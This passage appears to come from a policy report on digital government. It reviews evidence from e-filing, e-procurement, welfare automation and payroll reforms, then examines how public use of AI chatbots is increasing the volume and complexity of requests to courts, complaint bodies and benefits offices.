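Before electronic filing, firms in Tajikistan had to file tax returns in person and queue for officials' signatures, often with the same official each time. Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, studied 1,498 firms in the capital after the government introduced electronic filing. They could not stop any firm from filing online, so they gave a randomly chosen group training and help with registration. In that group 93 per cent of firms went online, against 60 per cent in the comparison group.

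The effect of filing online is the difference between the groups' average results divided by the 33-point difference in take-up. If the firms that got help spent an average of 1.6 fewer hours a month on tax, each firm that switched because of the help would have saved about 5 hours a month. Okunogbe and Pouliquen found roughly this saving, which was 40 per cent of the time firms spent on tax.

Tax revenue did not change significantly overall, but online filing doubled the tax paid by firms that the tax authority's risk score marked as more likely to evade, and payments by the rest seem to have fallen. Officials had probably been helping the riskier firms lower their bills. Some of the other firms said officials had pressed them to pay more than they owed, to meet revenue targets. Online filing was voluntary, though, and the gain in revenue faded as riskier firms went back to paper, 22 per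 cent of them within six months, against 9 per cent of the others.

Okunogbe also studied property tax in Liberia, where technology greatly improved the government's ability to identify who owed what. She told the World Bank (2022) that "having information and sending notices will not sustain increased tax payments" without credible enforcement.

### Buying roads

Electronic procurement puts tender documents online, so contractors don't have to collect them from an official who may prefer someone else. In 95 per cent of a sample of 190 road contracts tendered on paper in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, officials evaluated the price of only one bid.

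*Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2014) compared changes in regions that adopted electronic tendering with changes in regions that had not yet done so, using data on over 20,000 Indian road contracts and over 14,000 Indonesian tenders. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because regions that adopted early may have been improving for other reasons, but the results were similar in two very different countries.

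Quality improved, but governments did not pay noticeably less, and in India the researchers could rule out savings of more than 2.7 per cent. Independent inspectors' grades for Indian roads rose by about 12 per cent. The share of Indonesian construction projects finished on time rose from 5 to 20 per cent, while Indian projects were as late as before. The rules for choosing a winner stayed the same, but winning firms more often came from outside the region and tended to have better records elsewhere. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from letting better contractors in, with little sign that the old ones improved.

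A ministry that judged the system by prices alone would have concluded that it did nothing.

### Indiana's welfare offices

In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise its welfare system. The governor wanted to reduce fraud and costs. Until then, each family had a caseworker who guided it through the forms. Under the new system, people applied online or through call centres, where they spoke to a different person each time. Staff worked through a computerised queue of tasks. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM.

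The state switched 59 of its 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008, then halted the rollout because the system performed so badly. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared the automated counties with the others, leaving out the two most populous because they were so unlike the rest. Food stamp enrolment had followed almost the same path in both groups for 18 years before automation. One year after, it was 15 per cent lower in the automated counties than it would otherwise have been. Enrolment in cash assistance for families was 24 per cent lower, and enrolment in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, was 4 per cent lower.

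The three programmes differed in how often people had to prove again that they qualified. Families on cash assistance renewed every six months and had to report every change in income, while most Medicaid recipients renewed once a year. A lost document could end a benefit at each renewal, and IBM treated many mistakes as a refusal to cooperate. The notices did not explain what people had got wrong. One woman who missed an interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer lost her benefits, although she had called to explain.

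Wu and Meyer linked the welfare files to tax records and found some evidence that, among new applicants, administrative burdens discouraged those who needed help least, since the people who dropped out tended to be better off. Among people already receiving benefits, those who lost them tended to be poorer, less educated or disabled. Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and brought back local caseworkers, but Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2 per cent lower four years later.

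### Canada's payroll

Canada replaced its federal payroll arrangements with a system called Phoenix in 2016 and moved most of the work to a central pay centre. It had already cut many of the pay advisers who knew the rules. Public servants soon reported being underpaid, overpaid or not paid at all. The system initially cost C$309 million, according to infonews.ca's *Auditor general to study the modernization of the federal pay system*. A senior official has put the cost of fixing its problems at more than C$5 billion, an unaudited figure reported in GPA's *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation*.

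At the end of September 2025, the pay centre had a backlog of 233,653 transactions affecting 133,619 people, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* (2026). The backlog was down from a peak of 447,080, but 155,217 of the remaining transactions were more than a year old, and 7 per cent were more than six years old.

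The government is now replacing Phoenix with Dayforce. The estimated cost is more than C$4.2 billion, excluding much of what individual departments will spend on the move. Auditor General Karen Hogan called the estimate "rough" and expects the true cost to be higher, Global News reported. One of the main lessons officials drew from Phoenix was to simplify the pay rules before buying software. They have not yet agreed simpler rules with the unions, so the department is paying for extensions that let Dayforce handle the old ones. In January 2026 it also brought the move forward by about three years, partly to avoid running two systems for longer than necessary.

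### Why some systems worked

Spending on Bihar's jobs scheme and enrolment in Indiana's cash assistance both fell by 24 per cent. To a finance ministry, the two falls would look like the same success. Only evidence from outside the office showed the difference, through a household survey in Bihar and tax records on people who had left the programme in Indiana. Offices' own performance measures can mislead even more. Some Indiana call-centre staff recommended denials early to appear to be processing cases on time.

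| System | Staff who gained or lost | People the system failed |
|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh Smartcards | Dishonest officials lost, but state leaders backed the reform | Could receive wages without a card |
| Bihar fund flow | Officials lost control of the money and lobbied to end it | Waited longer for wages |
| Ghana tablets | Collectors earned more commission | Not applicable |
| Tajik online filing | Officials lost regular contact with firms | Could file on paper |
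| Indiana automation | Caseworkers lost their own caseloads | Had to reapply or appeal, which could take months |
| Phoenix | Pay advisers lost their jobs or moved to the pay centre | Joined the backlog |

Staff who lose from a system can often get it shut down even when it works, as Bihar's officials did. In Madina, collectors with tablets earned about 68 cedis more in commission on average, which gave them a reason to use the tablets well. HITECH paid American hospitals to create a similar incentive. Commission would be a poor idea in a benefits office, where staff might earn it by closing cases badly, but an office could still give its staff something they want from the new system, such as fewer duplicate forms.

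The evidence on fallbacks is mixed. In Andhra Pradesh a worker without a card still got paid, and access to the scheme improved. In Indiana and Jharkhand people with inadequate documents or failed identity checks could lose benefits they were entitled to. In Tajikistan, though, likely evaders used the paper filing fallback to escape tax. A benefits office probably can't tell in advance which of the people avoiding its online form are dishonest and which have no computer. We would still keep the fallback for benefits, because losing food or rent money harms a claimant more than missing some tax harms a treasury.

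The weak point in tax collection is following up on unpaid bills. In Ghana, only 22 per cent of local governments took anyone to court for unpaid property tax, and the tablets worked because collectors returned to properties in person. Michigan had the opposite problem with MiDAS, its unemployment insurance software, because the state acted on fraud findings without first checking whether they were true.

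The systems that worked also changed fewer things at once. The tablet replaced a search for a house, and online tendering replaced a visit to collect papers. Indiana replaced the caseworkers, the files and the point of contact together. Nearly 11,000 documents were already waiting to be dealt with in December 2007, but the state added two more groups of counties in 2008. By early 2009 the number of lost documents had reached almost 283,000.

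These comparisons come from a handful of cases that aren't a random sample of reforms. A government that lets economists randomise the rollout of a reform is probably more confident and better organised than most, so the experiments may well overstate what an average agency would achieve.

### Estonia

Admirers of digital government most often mention Estonia, a country of about 1.3 million people. Its public databases have exchanged records through a shared system called X-Road since 2001, and since 2002 residents have had a compulsory identity card they can also use to sign documents. The law bars agencies from setting up separate databases to collect the same data, so an official can usually look up an address instead of asking for it again. For many of their records, people can also see which officials have viewed them.

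The evidence for the benefits is weaker than Estonia's reputation suggests. Estonian officials have long said that digital signatures save 2 per cent of GDP a year and that each person saves five working days. Five days are 2 per cent of a working year of about 250 days, which may be where the GDP figure comes from. The estimate depends on an assumption about how long people would have spent on paperwork. Estonia introduced these systems nationally, so there is no part of the country without X-Road to use as a comparison.

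Tax provides better evidence. In November 2014 Estonia began requiring firms to report their larger business invoices, which let the tax authority match a buyer's claim against the seller's return. The European Commission estimates that the share of VAT that went unpaid fell from more than 10 per cent in 2013 to around 5 per cent a few years later. The reporting rule doesn't explain the whole fall, because the economy was growing and unpaid VAT fell in other EU countries too. Having the data was also not enough by itself. Uganda's tax authority held both the buyers' and the sellers' reports of trades between firms, but had not noticed that most of them disagreed.

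Estonia had unusual advantages. It built much of its administration from scratch after independence in 1991, so it had few old systems to keep running. Its banks had moved customers online early and let them use their bank logins for public services. For a department like DWP, with decades of old software and no compulsory identity card, the rule against asking people for the same information twice would be easier to copy than the rest of Estonia's system.

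Relying on a single card is also risky. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 760,000 Estonian cards, and that November the government suspended the cards' digital certificates until the holders updated them. People who also had a login on their phones could still use online services.

### How far this carries over to language models

There is much less good causal evidence on AI in public offices than on these older systems. The Delhi tax study is one of the few field experiments. Its model was accurate, but cancellations and recovered tax did not rise because the department did not follow up, much as in Liberia. The British Copilot evaluations relied mostly on users' self-reports. Recent causal work, such as the 2025 paper on Jharkhand, still concerns fingerprints and databases. Predictions about what language models will do for state capacity are therefore based partly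 on analogy with these older systems.

The lessons about organisations probably carry over best to AI, because they concern what an office does with a tool's output. A benefits office that saves an hour a day with a language model has to decide how to use that time, as a collector in Madina with a tablet did. The collectors had an obvious next task and a reason to do it. Most officials with Copilot had neither, which may be part of why their reported savings are so hard to find in the service.

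These effect sizes don't transfer to language models. Smartcards and electronic invoices reduced theft by taking choices away from officials, because money moved only after a check that officials could not easily bypass. A language model makes judgements itself or drafts them for an official to sign. It could speed up reading a PIP file, but there is little reason to expect it to cut leakage by 41 per cent.

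Language models could also remove some of the burdens that made the older systems fail. Much of the delay in Bihar came from typing workers' names into a database, and software that reads a photograph of the paper register might do that in seconds. In Indiana, a model could have told applicants in plain words which payslip was missing before the deadline. But it could also have sent out denials faster than any call centre. An agency that judged a model by how many cases it closed would repeat Indiana's mistake.

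AI is also harder to evaluate than Andhra Pradesh's cards, which worked in much the same way throughout the two-year study. AI companies now replace their models several times in two years, so an equally careful trial might describe a tool that nobody still uses. Testing the whole process, including the staff and the appeals, would probably give results that stay useful for longer than testing the model alone.

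Well-run digital states may also hide their failures better. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Those governments may make fewer mistakes, but Niu suspects that they deal with more of them internally, out of sight of voters and journalists. The data show only an association, which fits both explanations.

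An agency could find out which is true of it as Banerjee and colleagues did, by asking the people it serves. A yearly survey of claimants, including those who gave up partway or whose benefits stopped, would have exposed Indiana's problem within months. It would also cost very little compared with a $1.3 billion contract.

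## What happens when the public uses AI and agencies do not

Bihar and Indiana each chose when to change their welfare systems and could stop when the change went badly. An office cannot choose when its claimants start or stop using language models. It receives AI-written letters by post and email whether or not any of its staff have a licence for AI.

### From cheap text to a longer queue

Suppose a PIP claimant thinks a letter challenging her award has a one-in-five chance of winning her an extra £1,000, an expected gain of £200. Writing it herself would take two evenings and cause her a lot of worry. She would pay £250 to avoid that, so she lets the decision stand. If a chatbot makes the task easy enough that she would pay only £20 to avoid it, she writes the letter, although her entitlement has not changed.

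Schmitz and colleagues rely on the same reasoning, that people make a request when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. They accept that this describes individuals badly, because stigma and habit also matter, but think it often describes whole populations well. A chatbot reduces the effort, so it brings in people for whom a request was not worth making before. Some of them have strong cases but little energy, and others have weak cases that are worth trying only when it takes almost no effort.

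AI can also raise the expected gain from a claim by finding a rule the claimant didn't know or making the letter more persuasive. Some companies have a financial reason to increase the number of claims further. Claims management firms have long submitted templated claims for things like flight delays in return for a share of the money, and some companies now advertise AI for the same purpose.

An office doesn't get more staff when it receives more letters. Deborah Evans, who heads a body representing local government lawyers in Britain, told the Guardian in November 2026 that a council has one budget and gets no extra money when complaints increase.

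Suppose an office can handle 100 requests a week and receives 95. The table shows what happens if requests rise to 110, if each request takes 10 per cent longer, and if both happen.

| | Requests a week | Cases the office can handle | Weekly growth in backlog | Extra wait after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 100 | None | None |
| More requests | 110 | 100 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Longer requests | 95 | 91 | 4 | 2 weeks |
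| Both | 110 | 91 | 19 | 11 weeks |

The office started with room for five more cases a week, so a backlog forms if either the number of requests or the time each takes rises by just over 5 per cent. The backlog then grows until the office finds more capacity or the wait discourages people from making requests.

Everyone joins the same queue, so a claimant who wrote two clear pages by hand also waits 11 weeks longer. While they wait, people tend to write again to ask what is happening, and a chatbot makes those letters easier to write too.

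Successful requests also increase spending. Schmitz and colleagues note that DWP bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If many more entitled people claim, the budget will be too small even if the office keeps up with the paperwork.

### How Schmitz and colleagues found 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues coined the term *agentic flooding* for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. They define agents broadly enough to include an ordinary chatbot that can search the web.

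They searched the same 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts, tax and public consultations, in 12 countries, including Britain, Brazil and Estonia. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI might be straining. After a first check, further model calls gathered evidence on 2,210 of them and criticised the resulting records, for up to five rounds per service. Schmitz then made the final decision on every case.

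A case had to pass three tests. It had to be plausible that AI made the request easier to submit. Officials or another good source had to show that demand had changed in a way consistent with this. And the government or a reputable outsider had to say that AI was involved. The last test ruled out the most candidates, and 84 cases in 11 countries passed all three.

Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases, or 69 per cent, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Nineteen cases came from courts and legal services, 10 from regulatory complaints and nine from benefits. In 87 per cent of cases, people used a language model to write legally sophisticated text.

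Schmitz and colleagues recorded longer or more complicated requests in 76 cases and a greater number of requests in 50, with 42 showing both. Limiting how many requests each person can make would not reduce the time it takes to read a long or complicated one. Most users acted in good faith, though some people in Brazil applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and a few organised campaigns submitted information requests or challenges to voter registrations in bulk.

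Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the surges, or say how common surges are. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of those series started to rise before ChatGPT's release. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that most of the cases were flat until 2022 and then climbed, but the data cannot show this. Officials can recognise AI prose in a letter but not in a short online form, so the method could miss AI-driven surges in services that use forms. Nobody independently repeated Schmitz's coding, and the final decisions matched the model's recommendation 98 per cent of the time.

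The paper defends its findings by arguing that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. This is persuasive about complexity, since an English council lawyer who opens a complaint citing Canadian case law has seen the evidence. It is less persuasive about volume. Officials everywhere read the same news about chatbots, so their mistakes may not be independent, and a manager with a backlog may find it easier to blame the public's use of AI than a staffing cut.

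### Lawsuits without lawyers

Courts have the best data because they keep both case counts and the documents filed. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts from fiscal 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended about 11 per cent of these cases. Their share rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025.

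The number of pro se cases, in which a party has no lawyer, averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. By May 2026 it had reached 29,323 for that year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). If the count follows the federal fiscal year, which starts in October, the pace is at least 44,000 a year. Cases with lawyers on both sides held steady, so most of the additional people filing without lawyers probably would not have sued before.

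Almost all the growth in self-represented litigation came from plaintiffs. Their number nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 between 2015 and 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The rise was concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is most of the work, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. In fields like patents, which need experts and long exchanges of evidence, the self-represented share barely changed.

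By the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and responses) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because the number of cases also nearly doubled, total docket entries per court rose by 158 per cent. This corresponds to the last row of the queue table, where both volume and complexity rise. Yet the share of cases that courts finished within 180 days did not change. Judges and clerks may be working harder or giving each case less time, but the data can't show which.

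Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector over 1,600 complaints. It flagged one in 800 from the years before AI, 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

They don't claim that AI caused the surge, since everyone got access to each model at once and there is no unaffected group to compare. Tashea, a critic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, suggests that hard times could explain some of it. Consumer debt and defaults have grown, and filings by self-represented people also rose by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, before AI could have been the reason. Economic trouble could also explain why the filings are concentrated in credit and foreclosure cases. But the self-represented share stayed at about 11 per cent through the financial crisis, and the 2025 count was 79 per cent above its old average, so AI probably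 accounts for a good part of the rise. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) separately analysed about 2.8 million filings and found a very similar increase, from 11.3 to 16.9 per cent of plaintiffs.

The European court figures are less reliable. Schmitz and colleagues cite a legal news report that some German social courts saw caseloads rise by 55 per cent in 2025 and largely blamed AI-generated claims, some with letters of more than 4,000 pages. The backlog at Duisburg's social court grew by 4.4 per cent, far less than a rise that large would have caused, so the surge must vary a lot between courts. Germany's highest social court has nonetheless warned that AI-generated objections and appeals could overload courts and agencies permanently, according to *When AI floods government services* by the Dutch research organisation TNO.

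The Guardian reported that individuals in Britain opened 14,000 employment tribunal cases between April and June 2026, 28 per cent more than a year earlier. The tribunals also completed fewer of these cases, leaving 70,000 open. Nobody has measured how many of the new cases involved a chatbot.

### Complaints, appeals and records requests

The largest series comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that takes complaints about banks and lenders. It received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026).

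AI is a poor explanation for most of that growth. TechCrunch's report of a fivefold rise since 2022 implies about 1.3 million complaints that year, and ChatGPT came out only in its last weeks. ProPublica put the 2019 total at around 280,000, so complaints had already more than quadrupled by then, though the two totals may have been counted somewhat differently. More than five million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports, and the CFPB attributes much of the increase to firms that charge people to clean up their credit records and use the complaint portal as a business tool.

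The CFPB could absorb the surge because it forwards complaints to companies instead of deciding them itself. In 2025 it passed on more than 5.9 million, and the companies answered over 99 per cent of them on time. A tribunal that must read and judge each case could not have kept up if its intake had quadrupled in two years.

The UK Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints mainly from social housing tenants, is often cited as an example of AI flooding. TechCrunch wrote that complaints to it rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000. The second figure matches the 7,008 decisions that Housing Today's *Housing Ombudsman case determinations up 30% on last year* reports for 2024–25. Decisions measure how many cases the office completes, and the ombudsman had beaten its target of deciding 1,400 more cases than the year before. The volume of enquiries and complaints did increase, but by 9 per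 cent, which is far from doubling.

Other British complaint bodies report record demand without attributing it to AI. Complaints to the ombudsman for English councils passed 20,000 for the first time in 2024–25, according to News from the Ombudsman's *Annual review of complaints launched* (2025). The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* describes people who feel let down by public services, and poor services would produce more complaints even without chatbots. Benefit appeals have risen by more than 60 per cent since 2022, according to Computer Weekly, but the number of people claiming disability benefits also grew in those years, which could explain part of the rise.

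Freedom of information requests to British government bodies rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025, according to Local Government Lawyer, which suspects a link with AI but says AI's share of the rise is uncertain. The bodies still answered most requests on time. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025–26, only 5 per cent above its earlier peak, according to *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Guardian's report.

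The length of complaints seems to be a bigger problem for the councils than their number. Before chatbots, the average complaint to a council was about two pages long. Evans says most are now ten times as long, and she knows of one that reached about 200 pages. The extra pages are often legal argument, sometimes with invented cases. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reports a growing "wave" of such messages at Newport City Council in Wales. A senior caseworker for a Labour MP told the Guardian that about half of the emails her office receives involve AI. These are unaudited estimates by people who do the work, though they are unlikely to have imagined a tenfold change in length.

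American records offices receive requests from businesses as well as residents. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) describes start-ups that collect records from thousands of agencies and use AI to turn them into sales leads. Two companies, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year. A third, NationGraph, claims to send 10,000 a day, but this claim deserves some caution. Even counting only weekdays, that would be about 2.6 million a year, more than the record 1.7 million that all federal agencies received in 2025. Individuals use AI too. The researcher David Cuillier concluded that AI at least partly wrote 29 per cent or more of the requests sent to the Department of Education in July 2026, compared with almost none before 2025.

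For a small office, a few requests can be a lot of work. Kyle Rowe is the clerk of Panton, a Vermont town of 660 people, and also handles its budget, vendor payments and tax disputes. SmartProcure used to send a request about once a year and now sends one every quarter. Other companies send more specific requests at least monthly.

### What the public gains

A surge in requests is partly good news if people were previously missing out on things they were entitled to. ProPublica found that more than half of the complaints about credit reports in 2024 brought relief, and a wrong entry on a credit report can lose someone a flat or a job. The Housing Ombudsman upheld 71 per cent of the complaints it decided in 2024–25, according to CIH's *Housing Ombudsman publishes 2024–25 Annual Complaints Review* (2025). Housing Today gives roughly 85 per cent of those the Ombudsman investigated. On either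 figure, most tenants who got as far as a decision had a good case, and others with equally good cases may have given up earlier.

The gain per request seems to shrink as requests multiply, as one would expect if people with weaker cases join in. The three big American credit reporting agencies closed 1.3 million complaints with some non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, an increase of 62 per cent, while total complaints to the CFPB more than doubled. Some of that relief may have gone to people whose records were right, since a credit agency facing millions of disputes may find it cheaper to delete an entry than to check it.

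The evidence that the public gains from using AI is weakest in the courts. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy found little change in how such cases end. If that rate holds for the 18,280 extra cases in 2025, about 730 people would win cases they would not have brought before, and about 17,500 would lose. Each losing case also takes up a defendant's and a judge's time. Schmitz and colleagues likewise found no evidence that German claimants' chances of success have improved.

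Better writing can help a court even when the claimant loses. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, a senior magistrate judge in New York, said she had seen better pleadings from people without lawyers. She had also recently read a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that the cases it cited did not exist.

Freedman (2026) writes in *Drowning in slop* that difficult paperwork helps governments ration demand. But it selects people by stamina, education and spare time, which have little to do with who deserves the money. When Indiana made benefit renewals harder, it tended to push out the needier recipients. Chatbots make the paperwork easier, and they may most help people who could never have written a letter alone.

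A formal, well-argued letter used to take effort, so officials could treat it as a rough sign of a serious grievance. Now that AI can write such letters, a trivial complaint about a missed bin collection can look the same as a careful account of neglect in a care home, and somebody has to read both to tell them apart. This is hardest on people with urgent cases, who used to stand out.

### How governments have responded

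Governments took some explicit action in 56 per cent of the 84 cases, but much of it was only advice. Schmitz and colleagues counted three kinds of action that were more substantial.

| Response | Cases | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, such as fees, limits and blocked access | 14 (17%) | Japan blocked some submissions to a consultation by internet address | People with little money, time or confidence |
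| Redesign of the service | 13 (15%) | South Korea let people check whether a case number is real | The agency, which pays years before it benefits |
| AI tools for staff | 21 (25%) | Brazil improved its detection of AI-generated medical certificates | Claimants, if the tool misses their point |

Advice to people who use AI to write requests is easy to give and probably helps a little. In May 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, published *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, which suggests wording that asks people to check that a request reflects what they need. Stockport Council's *Using AI to contact the council* passes this on to residents and adds that short requests usually get quicker answers. The guidance can't do much about a company that sends thousands of requests, and authorities still have to answer a badly drafted request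 if it contains a real one.

Friction works quickly. In the queue example, a fee that cut requests from 110 to 95 a week would immediately stop the backlog from growing. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests, citing AI, and some American states have made it easier for offices to refuse them. Some British bodies have set word limits on complaints or required a template, which also addresses their length.

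But a flat fee is hardest on people with little money. Thirty pounds is a minor expense for Starbridge, a records start-up that has raised $52 million, but it is several days' food for a person on benefits. Requiring a visit in person shuts out people who can't travel, and closing an online form takes away the help that AI gave to people who struggle with paperwork. Charging for a benefit application is also illegal in many countries. Some barriers are already failing, since software can now solve many of the puzzles websites use to block bots.

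Filters can also block genuine complaints. American credit reporting agencies use software that rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, a sensible defence against firms that send the same letter thousands of times. But two strangers who ask the same chatbot for help may well get similar sentences, and the software could treat both of their complaints as spam. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the CFPB has acknowledged that the agencies need to work out what to do about consumers who draft complaints with ChatGPT. In June 2026 the CFPB announced one of the biggest changes to its complaint process since it began taking complaints in 2011 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System*, 2026).

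Friction can also fall on whoever caused the complaint. The Housing Ombudsman raised the annual fee it charges landlords from £8.03 to £9.64 a home for 2026–27 to pay for more casework. It also set a target of resolving 80 per cent of cases within a year (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). Tenants still complain for free, and landlords have a small extra reason to fix problems before tenants complain. In 2025–26 more residents complained, but landlords settled more of the problems before they reached the Housing Ombudsman. In the Netherlands, where firms had been objecting to property tax valuations in bulk, a reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain kinds of request but left the homeowner's right to object unchanged.

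AI tools were the most common of the three responses, and nearly all of them handle a single step. Wiltshire Council is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft a first reply, with a person checking the facts. That could help with 20-page complaints, though a summary might leave out the one sentence that matters. If an office receives 110 requests a week instead of 100 and each takes 10 per cent longer, it has to cut the time per case by about 17 per cent to keep up, nearly three times the saving that British civil servants reported with Copilot, a general office assistant. Letting software decide cases alone would save more time, but the law limits automated decisions.

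Redesigning a service deals with both the volume and the complexity of requests, and makes the service easier for everyone to use. A structured form asks only for the facts the office needs, which leaves no room for 20 pages of case law from a chatbot. Checking identity lets an office limit requests per person, which stops bulk submissions without charging a fee. But the 13 redesigns that Schmitz and colleagues found were all small, because large ones need money, legislation and cooperation between agencies, and can take years. An office that starts a large redesign during a surge can't expect it to help in time.

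### How serious the strain is

Schmitz and colleagues studied "agentic flooding", in which public services receive large volumes of AI-generated communications. They found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but judged the strain modest compared with some earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns, and concluded that flooding does not pose a severe operational risk to governments. Local Government Lawyer's article on the paper, *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, was more alarming and said that authorities would soon run out of capacity unless they acted quickly.

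The evidence so far supports them. American courts are finishing cases at the usual pace, British bodies answer most information requests on time, and the CFPB forwards millions of complaints. The worst figures come from services where a successful claim brings money and the difficulty of claiming used to limit demand, such as German social courts and property tax objections. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in such services, including tax filing.

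However, their reassurance depends on friction, such as fees and limits. They think governments will cope because these measures have worked before, and they expect officials to use them because nothing else is fast enough once a surge has begun. A government that copes this way keeps its offices running by turning some people away, including some with good claims. Those people would not appear in the operational figures, much as in Indiana, where a shrinking caseload looked like a saving.

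To avoid that choice, Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check now which services are most exposed, add digital identity checks to those, and settle which responses the law allows. DWP could tell without much study that PIP reconsiderations are exposed, because successful claims are worth thousands of pounds a year, the effort of challenging a decision puts many people off, and the letter can be any length. An online form with a box for each scored activity would give officials the evidence in the order they need it, and a claimant's chatbot could fill it in. People without the internet would still need to use the telephone or post.

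## Two predicted outcomes for the state: weakness and overreach

A government that copes with a surge of requests by charging fees and setting word limits does less for some people than the law promises them. Samuel Hammond predicted in 2023 that AI would cause a retreat like this across much of American government. Other writers worry more that AI will give governments too much power. Hammond thinks weakness could lead to overreach, because a government that feels its authority slipping may turn to repression.

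### Hammond's argument

Hammond starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. A company could buy everything it needs from contractors, but it would have to find them, agree terms and check their work. When these *transaction costs* are high, hiring and supervising employees is cheaper. In the second part of his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond argues that governments exist for similar reasons. People who breathe a factory's smoke could in theory each negotiate with its owner, but it is far simpler for a government to tax the pollution.

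AI lowers the cost of finding information, striking bargains and monitoring people, so it should change what governments do, but that doesn't mean they will weaken. Cheaper monitoring could let regulators write much more detailed rules, or it could let agencies shrink because software checks compliance automatically. Hammond leaves open which will happen.

Hammond's prediction of a weaker state rests on two further premises. He expects AI to spread much faster through the private sector than through government, and he points out that constitutional rights restrain the American state but mostly not private organisations. Suppose AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector. The Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, would let a suspect refuse the test. Federal law bans employers from compelling staff to take one, but nobody could enforce the ban once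 software could spot a lie in a secret recording of someone's face. The most extreme monitoring would therefore move to private organisations, and liberal governments would lose power relative to the rest of society.

Public functions would then move to private bodies. In the third part, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in September 2023, Hammond notes that people already accept rules from private bodies that they would resent from a government, because they can leave. For example, casinos track how much customers drink, and comedy clubs confiscate phones. His main precedent is ride-hailing. Taxis' share of trips in New York City fell from about 90 to about 10 per cent in five years, and ratings on private platforms replaced much of what public licensing had done. He expects similar shifts towards AI arbitration, neighbourhood surveillance networks and private schools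 with AI tutors.

Hammond does not welcome this future, because he thinks individual rights have historically depended on strong central governments, and that rulers who see AI as a threat "will be tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". He proposes that governments adopt AI themselves and give up the functions it makes obsolete.

### The forecasts so far

Hammond's forecasts describe what happens if the American government changes little or not at all.

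| Forecast | Period | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses automate paperwork and compliance with models that fit easily into old processes | 2024–27 | About a quarter of American firms use AI, and most use appears light |
| AI lobbyists and robo-callers flood congressional offices | 2028–31 | One British MP's office thinks AI has a part in about half its emails, though many of these come from constituents |
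| AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, pushing civil disputes into private arbitration | 2032–35 | Many more Americans sue without a lawyer, but federal courts still finish the usual share of cases within 180 days |
| Some agencies face the equivalent of denial-of-service attacks | 2032–35 | Public services in 11 countries show strain, mostly modest |
| The tax office audits far fewer returns as AI makes them more complicated | 2032–35 | Too early to judge |

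The pressure on courts and agencies began years earlier than Hammond expected, but it has not overwhelmed them. So far, people have brought more disputes to public courts. His forecasts for the early 2030s could still come true.

The claim that language models would fit easily into old processes is the most clearly wrong. Most organisations, including private ones, have found this hard, which weakens the premise that firms will pull far ahead of the government.

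### The narrow corridor

Hammond takes his idea of a healthy balance from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), which argues that liberty depends on state and society keeping each other in check. If the state is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, the result is an *absent Leviathan*, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. If society is too weak to restrain its rulers, the result is a *despotic Leviathan*. Free societies stay in the corridor between these two outcomes by strengthening state and society together.

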